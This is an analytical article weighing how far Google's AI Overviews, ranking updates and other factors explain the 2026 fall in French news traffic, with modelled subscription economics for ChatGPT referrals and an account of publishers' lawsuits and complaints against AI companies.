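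How often a summary appears also depends on how the search is worded. Pew found summaries on 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, but on only 8 per cent of those with one or two words. People looking for a breaking story often type just a name or a place. Summaries are even rarer when readers search for a newspaper by name. About 97 per cent of searches for the Le Temps brand showed no Overview.

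Dreyfus's second-hand estimate that health, food and motoring content may have lost up to half its audience is harder to explain. At Le Temps, Overviews appeared on 17 per cent of queries about service and other long-lasting articles, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Even if nobody who saw an Overview clicked, a site with that rate would lose only about 17 per cent of its search visits. Specialist health and food sites may get many more questions that trigger summaries, or they may also have lost visits because of changes in Google's rankings. A British consultant reported falls of up to 50 per cent for buying guides and comparison pages in October 2025, so losses that large are possible for some kinds of article.

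Most newspapers publish both news and service articles, in different proportions. The research firm Enders Analysis found in July 2025 that about a third of the search keywords for the British tabloids The Sun and The Mirror triggered an AI Overview, compared with 16 per cent for The Telegraph, a subscription broadsheet. If every keyword brings in the same number of visits and each Overview removes 40 per cent of the clicks, the tabloids would lose about 13 per cent of their search visits and The Telegraph about 6 per cent.

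Breaking news is also less exposed because much of it reaches readers through Discover. Google already shows AI summaries in Discover in the United States, and Farcot considers their arrival in Discover the next risk for Le Temps, which gets more than 35 per cent of its traffic from it. If every article suggested there came with a summary, and clicks fell by the same 40 per cent as on news searches, Le Temps would lose at least 14 per cent of its traffic.

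## Is AI to blame for the fall in French news traffic in 2026?

French news sites lost more than a fifth of their visits in the year to September 2026. Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July, late in that period, so the launch provides a way to test Dreyfus's remark about scapegoats. If the summaries caused most of the fall, French traffic should have dropped after that date, and by more than in countries where Google changed nothing that summer.

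Publishers expected a shock. In JDN's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026), Marc Feuillée, who heads the press alliance APIG and the Figaro group, called the launch a turning point. Three trade bodies warned in a joint statement, published by GESTE (2026), that publishers elsewhere had lost up to 58 per cent of their clicks.

The September figures from the audience certifier ACPM, which cover 40 general news brands, looked like confirmation. Télé Satellite et Numérique's *Presse en ligne* reported that the brands' combined visits fell 20.8 per cent, from 2.14 billion in September 2025 to 1.70 billion a year later. Visits to their websites fell 22.9 per cent and visits to their apps 9.4 per cent.

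Readers open an app without going through a search engine, so AI Overviews can't explain much of the fall in app visits. If websites would have lost the same 9.4 per cent anyway, the part left to explain is

1 − (0.771 ÷ 0.906) = 14.9 per cent

and summaries are only one of the things that could have caused it. The calculation is rough because people who install a newspaper's app are unusually loyal, and some may have moved there from the website. At the local public broadcaster ici, website visits fell 55.8 per cent while app visits rose 21.8 per cent.

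### Seven French sites and six British ones

The media researcher Nikos Smyrnaios compared France with Britain, where Google introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode earlier. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, used Similarweb's monthly estimates for 13 general news sites from July 2025 to September 2026. These are the median changes between September 2025 and September 2026:

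| | Seven French sites | Six British sites |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | −22.1% | −26.6% |
| Visits from search | −26.4% | −31.6% |

By September, French sites had lost less traffic over the year than British ones, both in total and from search. If the French launch had caused a separate drop, French sites should have done worse than British ones after July. The French decline also began in April, three months before the launch.

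The monthly search figures are too erratic to support a stronger conclusion. French sites did seven points worse than British ones in July, ten points worse in August and five points better in September. A 15-point swing in one month could hide a substantial effect of AI Overviews, and Smyrnaios warns against reading anything into the direction of the gap. Individual sites also vary widely. Libération lost a larger share of its search visits than any British title, and The Guardian lost a smaller share than any French one.

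Similarweb's estimates seem more accurate for the group than for single titles. Its estimate of the median fall, 22.1 per cent, is close to ACPM's figure of 22.9 per cent for websites. But Similarweb estimates that Libération lost 49.9 per cent of its visits, while ACPM puts the loss at 32.5 per cent, according to *AI Overviews* (Fernandez, 2026). ACPM's figure includes the newspaper's apps, which may explain some of the difference.

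A more basic limit is that the comparison cancels out any cause France and Britain share. British readers already had summaries in September 2025, so the British figures show only what changed after that. If Google put summaries on more British searches during the year, or more people in both countries asked ChatGPT instead of searching, AI contributed to both declines and the comparison wouldn't show it. Smyrnaios's result is evidence against a separate French shock in July, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

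In a second set of British figures, the 20 largest news sites had a similar decline, losing 26 per cent of their traffic in a year, according to Ipsos data that Press Gazette analysed and TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in June. TechCentral.ie blamed AI search. But it also reported an annual fall of only 13 per cent in the United States, where Google made AI summaries standard in May 2024, so the countries that have had the summaries longest are not always losing the most traffic now.

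Smyrnaios's figures also imply that French sites lost many visits from sources other than search. Search supplies between a third and nearly half of these sites' audience. For total visits to fall by 22.1 per cent, visits from other sources must have fallen by about 20 per cent if search supplied a third of the audience, or about 18 per cent if it supplied half. These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly. Even if AI Overviews had caused the entire loss of search visits, they would account for only 40 to 60 per cent of the total loss.

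### Which French searches show a summary?

Smyrnaios also looked at 161 queries that brought visitors to three large French news sites, in early July and again in September. The share of clicks from queries with an AI Overview rose from 0.3 to 19.0 per cent, or to 24.7 per cent when he compared the same queries both times.

Hardly any of those clicks had to do with news. Queries that triggered a summary accounted for 61.4 per cent of clicks from navigation queries, in which people look for a brand or a service, but 2.9 per cent of clicks from information queries. Only 12 of the 161 queries triggered a summary, and none of the 12 was about current events. They included "amazon", "facebook", "meteo paris", "tour eiffel" and "pain perdu" (French toast).

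Another of the 12 was "programme tv", a search for television listings. It brought Le Figaro 361,000 clicks in September, more than the 260,000 from the paper's ten biggest information queries combined. Smyrnaios concludes that summaries threaten the service traffic that indirectly helps to pay for newsrooms. News traffic also fell, but on searches where Google showed no summary.

These shares allow a rough estimate of the clicks lost to summaries. Of every 100 clicks that remained in September, 19 came from queries with a summary. If a summary removes 40 per cent of clicks, as the American experiment suggests, those queries would have supplied about 32 without summaries. The sites would then have lost 13 clicks out of 113, or 11 per cent. For information queries alone, the same calculation gives a loss of 2 per cent. The true loss could be smaller, since someone who types "amazon" probably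 had no intention of visiting a newspaper's site. It could also be larger, if people find the television listings they want in the summary.

But Le Figaro's high-volume queries aren't typical of all searches. The Black Room, a group of four search consultants who sell audits of visibility in AI answers, checked 25,000 French queries on 9 August, on mobile and without personalisation. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of them triggered a summary. The share was 58 per cent among queries with fewer than 5,000 searches a month, but only 8.4 per cent among those with more than 50,000, which is close to the 12 in 161 that Smyrnaios found.

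Smyrnaios's sample therefore probably misses much of newspapers' exposure to Google's summaries. A newspaper's archive contains thousands of articles that a few people find every month through unusual queries, and Google shows summaries most often on those searches. If half of a site's search visits came from rare queries and half from popular ones, it would lose about 17 per cent of its search visits, assuming the same 40 per cent cut in clicks. Nobody has published the actual split for a French newspaper.

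How often summaries appear also depends on the subject of the query. The Black Room found them on 60 per cent of queries about a person, party or other named thing, but on only 21 per cent of queries about news stories that were no longer fresh, where Google still tended to show a row of news articles. Since 93 per cent of the queries in the sample were rare ones, the overall 55 per cent isn't the share of all French searches that show a summary. SE Ranking's *AI Overviews just launched in France* found summaries on 52.63 per cent of keywords, which isn't a share of all searches either. Its comparison with other countries is more informative. The French rate was nearly twice what SE Ranking had recorded in the first month in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

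Google's summaries cited at least one French press title in 40 per cent of cases. The celebrity magazine Gala got 18 per cent of those citations, more than Le Figaro, Le Parisien, Libération and Le Point combined. Le Monde was almost absent, although it ranks well in ordinary search results. It probably loses few visits directly as a result, because people rarely click on a summary's links, but it can't count on Google's summaries to advertise its articles in the way Dreyfus says ChatGPT does.

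### The first three months

In the earliest reports from the industry, Florent Rimbert of APIG said that publishers had seen no massive impact so far, though APIG had no combined figures. Jean-Paul Dietsch, who runs ACPM, saw no collapse in August but considered the month too unusual to judge. Rimbert added that a Google spam update that month made traffic harder to interpret at newspapers that keep service articles on a separate part of their site, Search Engine Journal reported.

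Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, compared clicks from Google to 963 websites of all kinds in the 28 days before the launch and the nine days after it. According to Fernandez, the median site lost 8.8 per cent of its clicks, and the median site with a French ".fr" address lost 12.3 per cent. For sites where more than a fifth of queries triggered a summary, the clickthrough rate fell by 23.1 per cent, or 24.8 per cent after an adjustment using a control group.

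The larger fall at sites with more summaries is good evidence that the launch reduced clicks, but weaker evidence of how large the loss was. Nine days at the end of July don't reliably represent the rest of the year, because many people in France are on holiday or about to leave. The sample also included sites other than news sites.

Pubstack, an advertising technology company, looked at how many advertising slots French publishers put up for auction. The number tends to rise and fall with page views, though publishers can also change it by altering their pages. At news sites, it was 10.8 per cent lower in July than a year before and 15.6 per cent lower in August, the first full month of AI Overviews. At entertainment sites, however, the annual decline shrank by 5 points between the two months. Pubstack found no sudden break and said it couldn't attribute the changes to Google.

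Axeptio, whose software asks website visitors for consent to cookies, has the most recent figures. It found that the number of human visitors to 5,372 French sites fell by an average of 7.5 per cent between the three months before the launch and the three months after it, which ended on 21 October. Khaled Ben Zina, Axeptio's head of data and AI, said in JDN's *AI Overviews* (2026) that the holidays couldn't explain the fall by themselves, because even travel sites, which are busy in summer, had lost 11.5 per cent.

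Travel sites are a weaker example because people often plan their summer holidays before 22 July. The period before the launch includes May and June, and the period after it includes all of August. Comparing the same dates in 2025 would show how much traffic normally falls between the two periods.

| Source | What it compares | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ACPM | visits to the websites of 40 news brands, September 2025 and 2026 | −22.9% |
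| ACPM | visits to their apps, same months | −9.4% |
| Smyrnaios | search visits to seven French news sites, same months | −26.4% |
| Pubstack | advertising auctions on French news sites, August 2025 and 2026 | −15.6% |
| Ahrefs | Google clicks to ".fr" sites, 28 days before and 9 days after the launch | −12.3% |
| Axeptio | visitors to 5,372 French sites, three months before and after the launch | −7.5% |

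The annual comparisons are larger partly because they include everything that went wrong between September 2025 and July 2026.

### What happened in April?

Google changed its ranking algorithm between 27 March and 8 April 2026. Sistrix counted 239 domains in France that lost positions and 17 that gained them. Smyrnaios thinks this change explains the start of the French decline better than AI Overviews do, because French traffic fell below the British trend then and stayed there.

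The timing is strong evidence, and a ranking update would also explain why some French titles lost so much more than others. But it doesn't explain why British sites lost even more over the year. French sites also lost visits that didn't come from search, which the update can explain only if it also changed which articles Google Discover suggests. How many visits a site loses when it ranks lower depends on the search, so the count of 239 domains doesn't show how many visits were lost.

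Newspapers also face new competition in Discover from websites full of AI-generated articles. GESTE, a trade body for online publishers, has tracked these sites' audience with Médiamétrie and the news site Next. The first survey, in GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025), found that they had 15.7 million visitors in October 2025. More than three-quarters of visits to these sites came from Google. By April 2026 they had 23 million monthly visitors, 46 per cent more than in October (GESTE, 2026).

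Some of that growth may come from a change in the list of sites. The first survey covered 251 sites that Discover had recommended, while the second covered 232, including some that Microsoft's news portal MSN had recommended. But Next's wider count also rose, from more than 8,800 such sites in December to nearly 15,000.

Discover can show a reader only so many articles, so each AI-generated one takes a place that a newspaper might have had. AI can therefore take traffic from newspapers even without summaries, and a publisher who complained about this would have reason to blame AI. The surveys don't show how many visits newspapers lost, because they count visitors, not visits. In the first survey, 84 per cent of the visitors also went to at least one news site every day, so most hadn't given up on the news.

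People have also long blamed social networks. The Sénat says the French increasingly get information from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and AI tools, which don't necessarily send readers to newspapers. Press advertising revenue fell from €3.1 billion in 2012 to €1.6 billion in 2025, so publishers were in trouble long before Google started writing summaries. But a shift that has gone on for years would produce a steady decline, and it is hard to see why that decline would speed up so much in April.

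### A busy year for news

People may also have had less reason to read the news in 2026. In September 2025 the French government fell after Prime Minister François Bayrou lost a confidence vote. Two days later, the ten most visited general news brands had between 0 and 43 per cent more visits than on the five previous Wednesdays (ACPM, 2025). The middle of that range is about 20 per cent. However, four of the five earlier Wednesdays were in August, when fewer people are at work.

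If traffic was 20 per cent above normal for that whole week, September 2025 would have had about 5 per cent more visits than a normal month. A normal September in 2026 would then show a fall of about 4.5 per cent, even if no readers had left. That is a fifth of the decline ACPM recorded. A longer political crisis would explain more of it.

ACPM's *Les tendances des médias numériques en 2025* (2026) lists July, August and October, but not September, as the three months of 2025 with the most visits to news brands, because of political events and extreme weather. Traffic in July and August 2026 is therefore being compared with high figures from the year before, and October's will be too. A large fall in October would be weak evidence that AI Overviews had started to do more damage.

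It is harder to tell whether the fall reflects a lasting loss of interest in news or a quiet year. The 9.4 per cent fall in app visits fits both explanations, since it involves people who once cared enough about news to install an app. ACPM's total for all digital brands rose by 3 per cent in 2025, but this is weak evidence against an earlier decline in newspaper audiences. At 90 billion visits, the total almost certainly includes Snapchat, the messaging app, which had 3.76 billion visits in September 2026 alone.

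### Le Monde's own traffic

Dreyfus told INfluencia in September that Le Monde's audience had not dropped suddenly since the launch, apart from the usual seasonal changes. He also pointed to the English edition, whose readers are mostly in the United States, England, Scandinavia and India, countries where Google already had AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal reported that the edition's traffic grew 7 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the same period of 2025.

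The growth shows that a news site can gain readers where summaries exist, but not that summaries are harmless, because many of these readers had them in both periods. The edition dates only from 2022, so it may also be growing because more people have heard of it, and it might have grown by more than 7 per cent without summaries.

The certified figures for September are worse than his account suggests. ACPM's *Classement des marques numériques septembre 2026* (2026) gives Le Monde 151.9 million visits across its website and apps. According to Fernandez, the newspaper reported on 9 October that this was 19.6 per cent less than a year earlier, which implies a loss of about 37 million visits. The 40 news brands together lost 20.8 per cent, so Le Monde did only slightly better than the rest of the French press.

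Both accounts can be true. A newspaper that lost most of those visits between April and July would see no sudden drop after the launch, but its traffic would still be a fifth below the previous September. Dreyfus was also speaking before ACPM published the September ranking, though he talked about scapegoats in Lisbon a month after his newspaper reported the fall.

Apps probably reduced the fall in the newspaper's total visits. If they supplied 36 per cent of its visits in September, as they did for the whole group in August, and app visits fell by 9.4 per cent, as they did for other brands, visits to its website must have fallen by about 24 per cent.

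Yet July and August were record months for new subscribers. Many of the lost visits may have come from people who would never have paid, or the summer's offers may have made up for the loss. Either way, a subscription newspaper can lose a lot of traffic for several months before its sales fall, and Dreyfus measures success by sales.

The ACPM total also helps check the 13-fold claim. If the website gets 64 per cent of Le Monde's visits and search supplies a third to a half of those, as at the sites Smyrnaios studied, search engines, mostly Google, send the paper roughly 32 to 49 million visits a month. Even at 13 times the conversion rate, ChatGPT would have to send 2.5 to 3.7 million visits a month to bring in as many subscribers. The generous guess of 330,000 ChatGPT visits used earlier is far below that.

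### Is AI a scapegoat in France?

AI Overviews are a poor explanation for the largest losses. Marianne lost 51.7 per cent of its visits in a year, Le Point 51.6 per cent and L'Express 43.8 per cent, while Ouest-France lost only 9.5 per cent. In the United States, summaries were measured to cut clicks by 40 per cent. At that rate, a magazine would lose 40 per cent of its visits if they all came from search and every search now showed a summary, so a magazine that lost half its traffic must have had other problems.

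For the average site, summaries probably matter but explain less than half of the fall. By the estimates above, sites lose 11 to 17 per cent of their search visits to summaries, depending on how many of those visits come from rare queries. If a third to a half of all visits come from search, that is 4 to 9 per cent of total traffic, which fell by about 22 per cent. Pubstack's figures for news sites worsened by an amount in that range, but this is weak support because its figures for entertainment sites improved. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of 13 sites.

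Arcom's estimate of 33 to 38 per cent would mean a much larger loss if it applied to all search visits. French search traffic did not fall by that much in the year to September, even including the effect of the ranking update.

Dreyfus is therefore mostly right about Google's summaries, at least for the first months after the launch. His claim has less support if "AI" also includes AI-generated sites in Discover and people who ask a chatbot instead of searching, because nobody has measured how many visits those take from French newspapers. Nor does this mean that the publishers have only themselves to blame. Google decided on both the ranking update and AI Overviews, so publishers may be right to blame Google even if they are wrong to blame AI.

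ACPM's figures for May and June 2027 should help to separate the effect of the ranking update from that of AI Overviews. The update will have affected traffic in both 2026 and 2027, while AI Overviews will have affected only the 2027 figures. If French news sites are still losing visits much faster than their apps are, AI Overviews will be harder to dismiss as a cause.

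## Could other publishers get the same result?

At other subscription newspapers, visitors from ChatGPT will probably also subscribe more often than visitors from Google search, because ChatGPT should filter out casual readers for any paper with a paywall. Whether these papers gain subscribers overall also depends on how many search visits they lose, and Le Monde is better placed than most to make a net gain.

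### Le Monde's advantages

Le Monde gets close to half of its revenue from digital subscriptions, so one paying reader is worth far more to it than hundreds who don't subscribe. A site funded by advertising earns about the same from either kind of visitor.

Dreyfus estimates that Le Monde wins 70 of every 100 new news subscribers in France, though Brooker gives no source for the figure. Le Monde gained 24,000 subscribers in July. If Dreyfus is right, the whole French market gained about 34,000, which leaves about 10,000 for all other publishers together, or fewer if some of Le Monde's new subscribers live abroad. Even if ChatGPT sent a rival many keen readers, most of those willing to pay for one newspaper might still choose Le Monde.

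The group's apps, which supplied 36 per cent of its traffic in August, limit how much total traffic falls when search visits decline. If search supplies half of the visits to a newspaper's website, a 17 per cent fall in search visits reduces total traffic by 8.5 per cent for a paper without an app, and by 5.4 per cent for one with Le Monde's share of app visits. Other publishers can build apps too, but attracting readers to them takes time.

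Le Monde's early start with OpenAI probably matters less than how well known the paper is. Rivals can still sign with OpenAI, and the citation studies suggest that a contract adds little to a publisher's visibility in ChatGPT. They would find it harder to match Le Monde's name recognition. A reader who sees its logo beside an answer about pensions already knows what the paper is and roughly what a subscription would give her.

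Other publishers could more easily copy Le Monde's choice of subjects. The newspaper has invested in coverage of relationships, education and ageing to attract new subscribers. People also ask chatbots for advice on these subjects, so such articles may attract more ChatGPT visitors than political news does. Dreyfus says the new subscribers stay once they begin to read about politics and culture.

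### Two publishers that lose the same visits

Suppose two publishers each lose 100,000 search visits a month and gain 5,000 visits from ChatGPT. One is a newspaper that earns all its money from subscriptions, which cost €144 a year. The other is a free site that earns two euro cents per visit from advertising. As in the earlier example, 0.02 per cent of the newspaper's search visitors and 0.26 per cent of its ChatGPT visitors subscribe.

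| Invented monthly example | Subscription newspaper | Free site |
|---|---|---|
| Lost with 100,000 search visits | 20 new subscribers (€2,880 in their first year) | €2,000 |
| Gained with 5,000 ChatGPT visits | 13 new subscribers (€1,872) | €100 |
| Result | 7 fewer subscribers (−€1,008) | −€1,900 |

The newspaper loses subscribers even if ChatGPT visitors subscribe at 13 times the rate of search visitors. It has lost 20 search visits for each ChatGPT visit it gained, so it would need ChatGPT visitors to subscribe at 20 times the rate to break even. The free site loses 95 per cent of the income it used to get from those search visits, and a higher conversion rate wouldn't help because it has nothing to sell to keen readers.

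The newspaper may do better than this, because the people who stop arriving from search are probably the ones who were least likely to pay. Piano's figures for French media implied that the lost visitors were worth a little under half as much as the average search visitor. The newspaper would then lose about nine subscribers instead of 20. In general, it gains subscribers if

ChatGPT visits gained × ChatGPT's multiple over search > search visits lost × relative value of a lost visitor

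With 5,000 ChatGPT visits, the result depends on how many times more likely ChatGPT visitors are to subscribe than Google visitors. The second row of this table uses 2.4, the multiple that Microsoft Clarity found across 1,277 publisher sites.

| ChatGPT's conversion rate relative to search | If lost visitors were average | If lost visitors were worth 45% of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | −7 subscribers | +4 subscribers |
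| 2.4 times | −18 subscribers | −7 subscribers |

The figure of 5,000 visits is realistic. A site that lost 17 per cent of its search visits, the higher of the earlier estimates for France, would have gone from about 590,000 to 490,000. News sites get one visit from chatbots for every 73 to 179 from search, so this site would get between 2,700 and 6,700 from chatbots. With a 13-fold rate and the less damaging kind of loss, it needs about 3,500 to break even. So even a paper that matched Le Monde's ratio could end up with slightly more or slightly fewer subscribers, and one with a more ordinary ratio would very likely lose some.

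A licence fee could change the result for either publisher. The free site would need €22,800 a year to make up for the visits it lost. It is in a weaker position to ask for the money because anyone can read its articles, so an AI company may see no reason to pay. The site can block the company's bots, but it has no paywall as a further barrier.

### Local, free and smaller titles

In Chartbeat's figures, small publishers lost nearly three times as large a share of their Google search traffic as large ones. Changes in Google's ranking can also hurt small sites more, so the difference doesn't prove that AI did.

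Bauer Media, a German magazine group, partly blamed AI search for the April closure of its German digital division, according to PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* (2026). Tyto's *AI Dispute Adds Heat to a Harsh Summer for the French Press* (2026), a briefing from a public relations firm, described months of closures, restructuring and job cuts in France. Many of those cuts must have been planned before Google launched its summaries on 22 July, so the launch can't have caused them.

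Some evidence suggests that smaller titles can do well. Visitors from ChatGPT to the free newsletter that Owens described signed up at 3.6 times the rate of visitors from Google search, so a publisher doesn't need a famous name to get a high rate. Among the French titles with published losses, the regional daily Ouest-France did much better than the national magazines, perhaps because local news is harder to replace. Few other sites report a town council's latest decisions. But Ouest-France is a large newspaper, and it is only one example.

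Small titles that have signed with AI companies have published almost nothing about the results, including how many subscribers they gained and how much money they received. The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026) advised publishers to find out whether an AI company is offering them a product partnership or "just a defensive payout". Le Monde's contracts give it technology and links as well as money. A small publisher might be offered only money, and may not be able to afford lawyers to ask for more.

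Governments can negotiate for small publishers instead. DW Akademie's *Breaking the News?* (2026) reported that South Africa's competition commission got Google to agree to pay €40 million over five years to support local and national media. That is €8 million a year for a whole country's press, well below the about €13.8 million that OpenAI reportedly pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith alone. The payment settles a dispute about Google's search engine, so Google isn't paying for AI use, but the money reaches titles that no AI company would bother to negotiate with.

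### The New York Times goes to court

The New York Times shares most of Le Monde's advantages. It gets most of its revenue from subscriptions and is even better known, yet it is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity for copyright infringement. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, explained why in June at the WAN-IFRA congress in Marseille.

Sulzberger said that AI companies need talent, computing power, energy and data, but pay for only the first three and take the data without permission. The Media Leader's *New York Times publisher warns journalism faces its ‘Napster moment’* reported that the New York Times spent more than $2 billion in 2025 on nearly 500,000 articles, photographs, videos and podcasts. That is about $4,000 each. An AI company can copy one for almost nothing. If its summary replaces a visit to the newspaper, the company gets the audience for reporting that the newspaper paid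 for.

A high conversion rate doesn't answer this argument, because it leaves out the people who never visit. Sulzberger also said that AI models send visitors to websites at a rate 96 per cent lower than Google search. If one takes that as a rate per search, and ChatGPT's visitors subscribe at 13 times the rate of Google's, then

0.04 × 13 = 0.52

and a newspaper gets about half as many subscribers from a search in ChatGPT as from one on Google. The break-even point is a referral rate 92 per cent below Google's. The American browsing data from Shi and colleagues put ChatGPT's rate only 83 per cent lower, and at that rate the newspaper would gain subscribers when people switched. But their figure covers all websites, and news sites probably do worse than average. The true rate for news could easily fall on either side of the break-even point, so this part of the disagreement can't be settled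 without data from newspapers.

Sulzberger's figures on traffic are weaker evidence. He said the largest American news sites had lost more than 45 per cent of their traffic, over a period that The Audiencers gave as four years. AI Overviews can't explain the earlier losses, because Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, about halfway through that period.

The lawsuits ask the courts to decide whether AI companies may use journalism without a licence. The answer depends largely on "fair use", an American legal rule that allows some copying without permission. By June, the cases had taken two and a half years and cost more than $20 million (about €17 million), nearly a quarter of what Le Monde earned from digital-only subscribers in 2025. Sulzberger acknowledged that most news organisations can't afford this, which is a good practical argument for Dreyfus's advice to sign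 contracts. If the New York Times wins, however, publishers that never sued will be able to ask for higher fees, and Le Monde could benefit at its next renewal.

Sulzberger accepts contracts but told publishers to check that a deal pays something close to fair value. The New York Times has a content deal with Amazon. There is little contradiction in the newspaper suing companies that didn't pay and selling to one that does, though DW Akademie described the combination as "complex and often contradictory". Le Monde similarly blocks the bots of companies without a contract. Sulzberger called the profession "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, the published text of his speech. He wants publishers to act together, while Dreyfus negotiated alone and then urged the others to follow.

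### News agencies set conditions

On the panel in Lisbon, Julie Pace of the AP also pointed to the agency's long experience of serving different kinds of customers, from newspapers to broadcasters, according to Editor and Publisher. Press reports quote little of what Paul Bascobert of Reuters said there, but Reuters' editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, had explained its approach in a lecture in Sydney in July.

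Galloni called AI a "potentially existential challenge" for journalism. *Reuters Editor Warns AI Poses ‘Existential’ Threat to Journalism* (Katz, 2026) summarised the threat as depending on whether AI companies pay publishers fairly. The full text, in RadioInfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter, the less people believe* (2026), supports that reading. Galloni feared that AI companies would keep taking publishers' work and audiences without paying, and saw "no principled reason" not to sell them verified reporting on the right terms.

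Reuters requires its AI customers to credit the agency, pay a fair price and preserve the meaning of its reports, and it demands a correction if they change the meaning. Le Monde's published terms have no equivalent to that last condition, which would help any newspaper whose logo appears beside a chatbot's mistake.

The agencies' experience doesn't easily apply to newspapers, which lose more when readers stay in a chat. But agencies depend on newspapers and broadcasters as customers, so they would suffer later if AI made those customers poorer. Galloni also reported that 10 per cent of news consumers worldwide now use chatbots for news, up by nearly half from a year ago, and that 16 per cent of those under 35 do. A newspaper that loses visits from these younger readers loses them at the age when Le Monde hopes to win its future subscribers.

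### What French publishers want from Google

The French complaints are about Google. On 11 August APIG, an alliance of nearly 300 newspapers, asked the Autorité de la concurrence to enforce commitments Google made in 2022. These commitments, which bind Google until July 2027, require it to negotiate with publishers in good faith, be transparent and not discriminate. APIG says Google launched its summaries before any proper negotiation. APIG doesn't object to the technology, but it wants Google to ask permission first and pay separately for this use of its members' articles.

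APIG has reason to hope, because the Autorité de la concurrence fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024 in disputes over payments to the press. Landauro's *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI* reported that APIG now wants an order like the one the authority issued against Meta in July. Publishers had accused Meta of imposing its own way of calculating payments while withholding the information they needed to check it, according to the authority's *Droits voisins* (2026). The authority ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith, and PPC Land reported that Meta had 15 days to hand over data on payments.

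When the authority announced the order, its president, Benoît Cœuré, said that Google must also pay for protected content it uses in AI Overviews, according to APIG's statement as translated by CEPIC. But no French court or regulator had ruled on the question by the time APIG filed its complaint. France's neighbouring rights were designed for headlines and short extracts shown next to a link. A summary can contain an article's substance without repeating its sentences, and Google could argue that the rights don't cover such summaries. The authority can decide more easily whether Google negotiated properly before the launch than it can decide this question.

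Google replied the next day that it had updated its method of paying the press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026). Tyto added that Google says it notified publishers and proposed a new payment model. APIG describes the offer as a simple update to the existing licence. Google and APIG may be describing the same document, but nobody outside the talks can judge whether the offer is generous without knowing the amounts. Google also told AFP that the summaries let people ask more complex questions, according to *French newspapers target Google over AI summaries*.

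On 29 October five other organisations complained to the European Commission about Google. They represent magazines, the specialised press, independent news sites, online publishers and digital marketing businesses. They want the Commission to use evidence from France in an investigation it opened in December 2025. That investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10 per cent of Google's worldwide revenue. The organisations have published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

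The complaint may contain evidence that bears directly on Dreyfus's argument. Belly (2026), in *AI Overviews et AI Mode*, reported losses of subscriptions as well as traffic since July, when Le Monde's record summer began. If the losses are real, at least some publishers with paywalls are having the opposite experience. These would likely include magazines, since Le Point and Marianne lost about half their visits in a year. But until the groups publish numbers, nobody can check how many subscriptions were lost or compare the losses with the usual summer cancellations.

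| Who | Whom it concerns | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity | a ruling that they infringed its copyright |
| Reuters | AI companies that license its news | credit, fair payment and accurate use |
| APIG | Google | negotiation in good faith, prior permission, separate payment |
| Five French organisations | Google | action by the European Commission |
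| Le Monde | AI companies | citations with links, payment and visits |

### Can a publisher refuse?

Le Monde could block OpenAI's bots without losing its place on Google. The European Publishers Council argued in its own complaint in February that publishers had no such choice with Google, because to stay visible in search they had to accept that Google would use their articles in its AI features.

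In June, Google announced that websites could leave AI Overviews and AI Mode, on the same day the British competition regulator ordered it to give publishers that choice. *AI Overviews en France* (Himoff, 2026), a column by an advertising executive, lists three promises Google made for the French launch. Leaving would not affect a site's ranking, publishers would get data on how often the AI features showed their pages, and Google would pay for the articles it used in summaries.

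APIG still says that publishers lose visibility by leaving, which can be true even though their links keep their rank. If Le Figaro left, Google could still place a summary written from other publishers' articles above its link. In the American experiment, summaries at the top of the page halved the clicks on the first ordinary result. Le Figaro would presumably lose about as many clicks whether or not it had supplied the text, so leaving would win back hardly any readers. It would also lose its links in the summary, but people click those on only about 1 per cent of their visits to such pages, so that loss would be small.

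Opting out would work much better if nearly all publishers did it together, because Google might then have too little material for a good summary. But each publisher would be tempted to stay and collect the remaining links. The setting also covers a whole domain, so a newspaper can't protect its investigations while leaving its recipes in. Google is due to offer controls for single pages in March 2027 under the British order.

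Opting out of Google's AI search features doesn't earn publishers any money, either. Sajeeda Merali, who heads the Professional Publishers Association in Britain, told Digiday in *Google's forced AI opt out* that without a model for licensing "the commercial imbalance remains". In July the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the new opt-out setting and why. Foo reported in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* that their answers could determine the outcome of the investigation. The answers were due by 28 August, three days before Google finished introducing the setting worldwide, so few publishers can have had much experience of it when they replied.

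Dreyfus's advice to sign therefore applies best to chatbots, where a publisher can withhold its articles until the company agrees to pay and link. With Google, a publisher that refuses to sign still loses clicks to the summaries. Le Monde's position reflects this difference, since it shares APIG's views on payment and on the transparency of Google's algorithms, while its chief executive praises ChatGPT.
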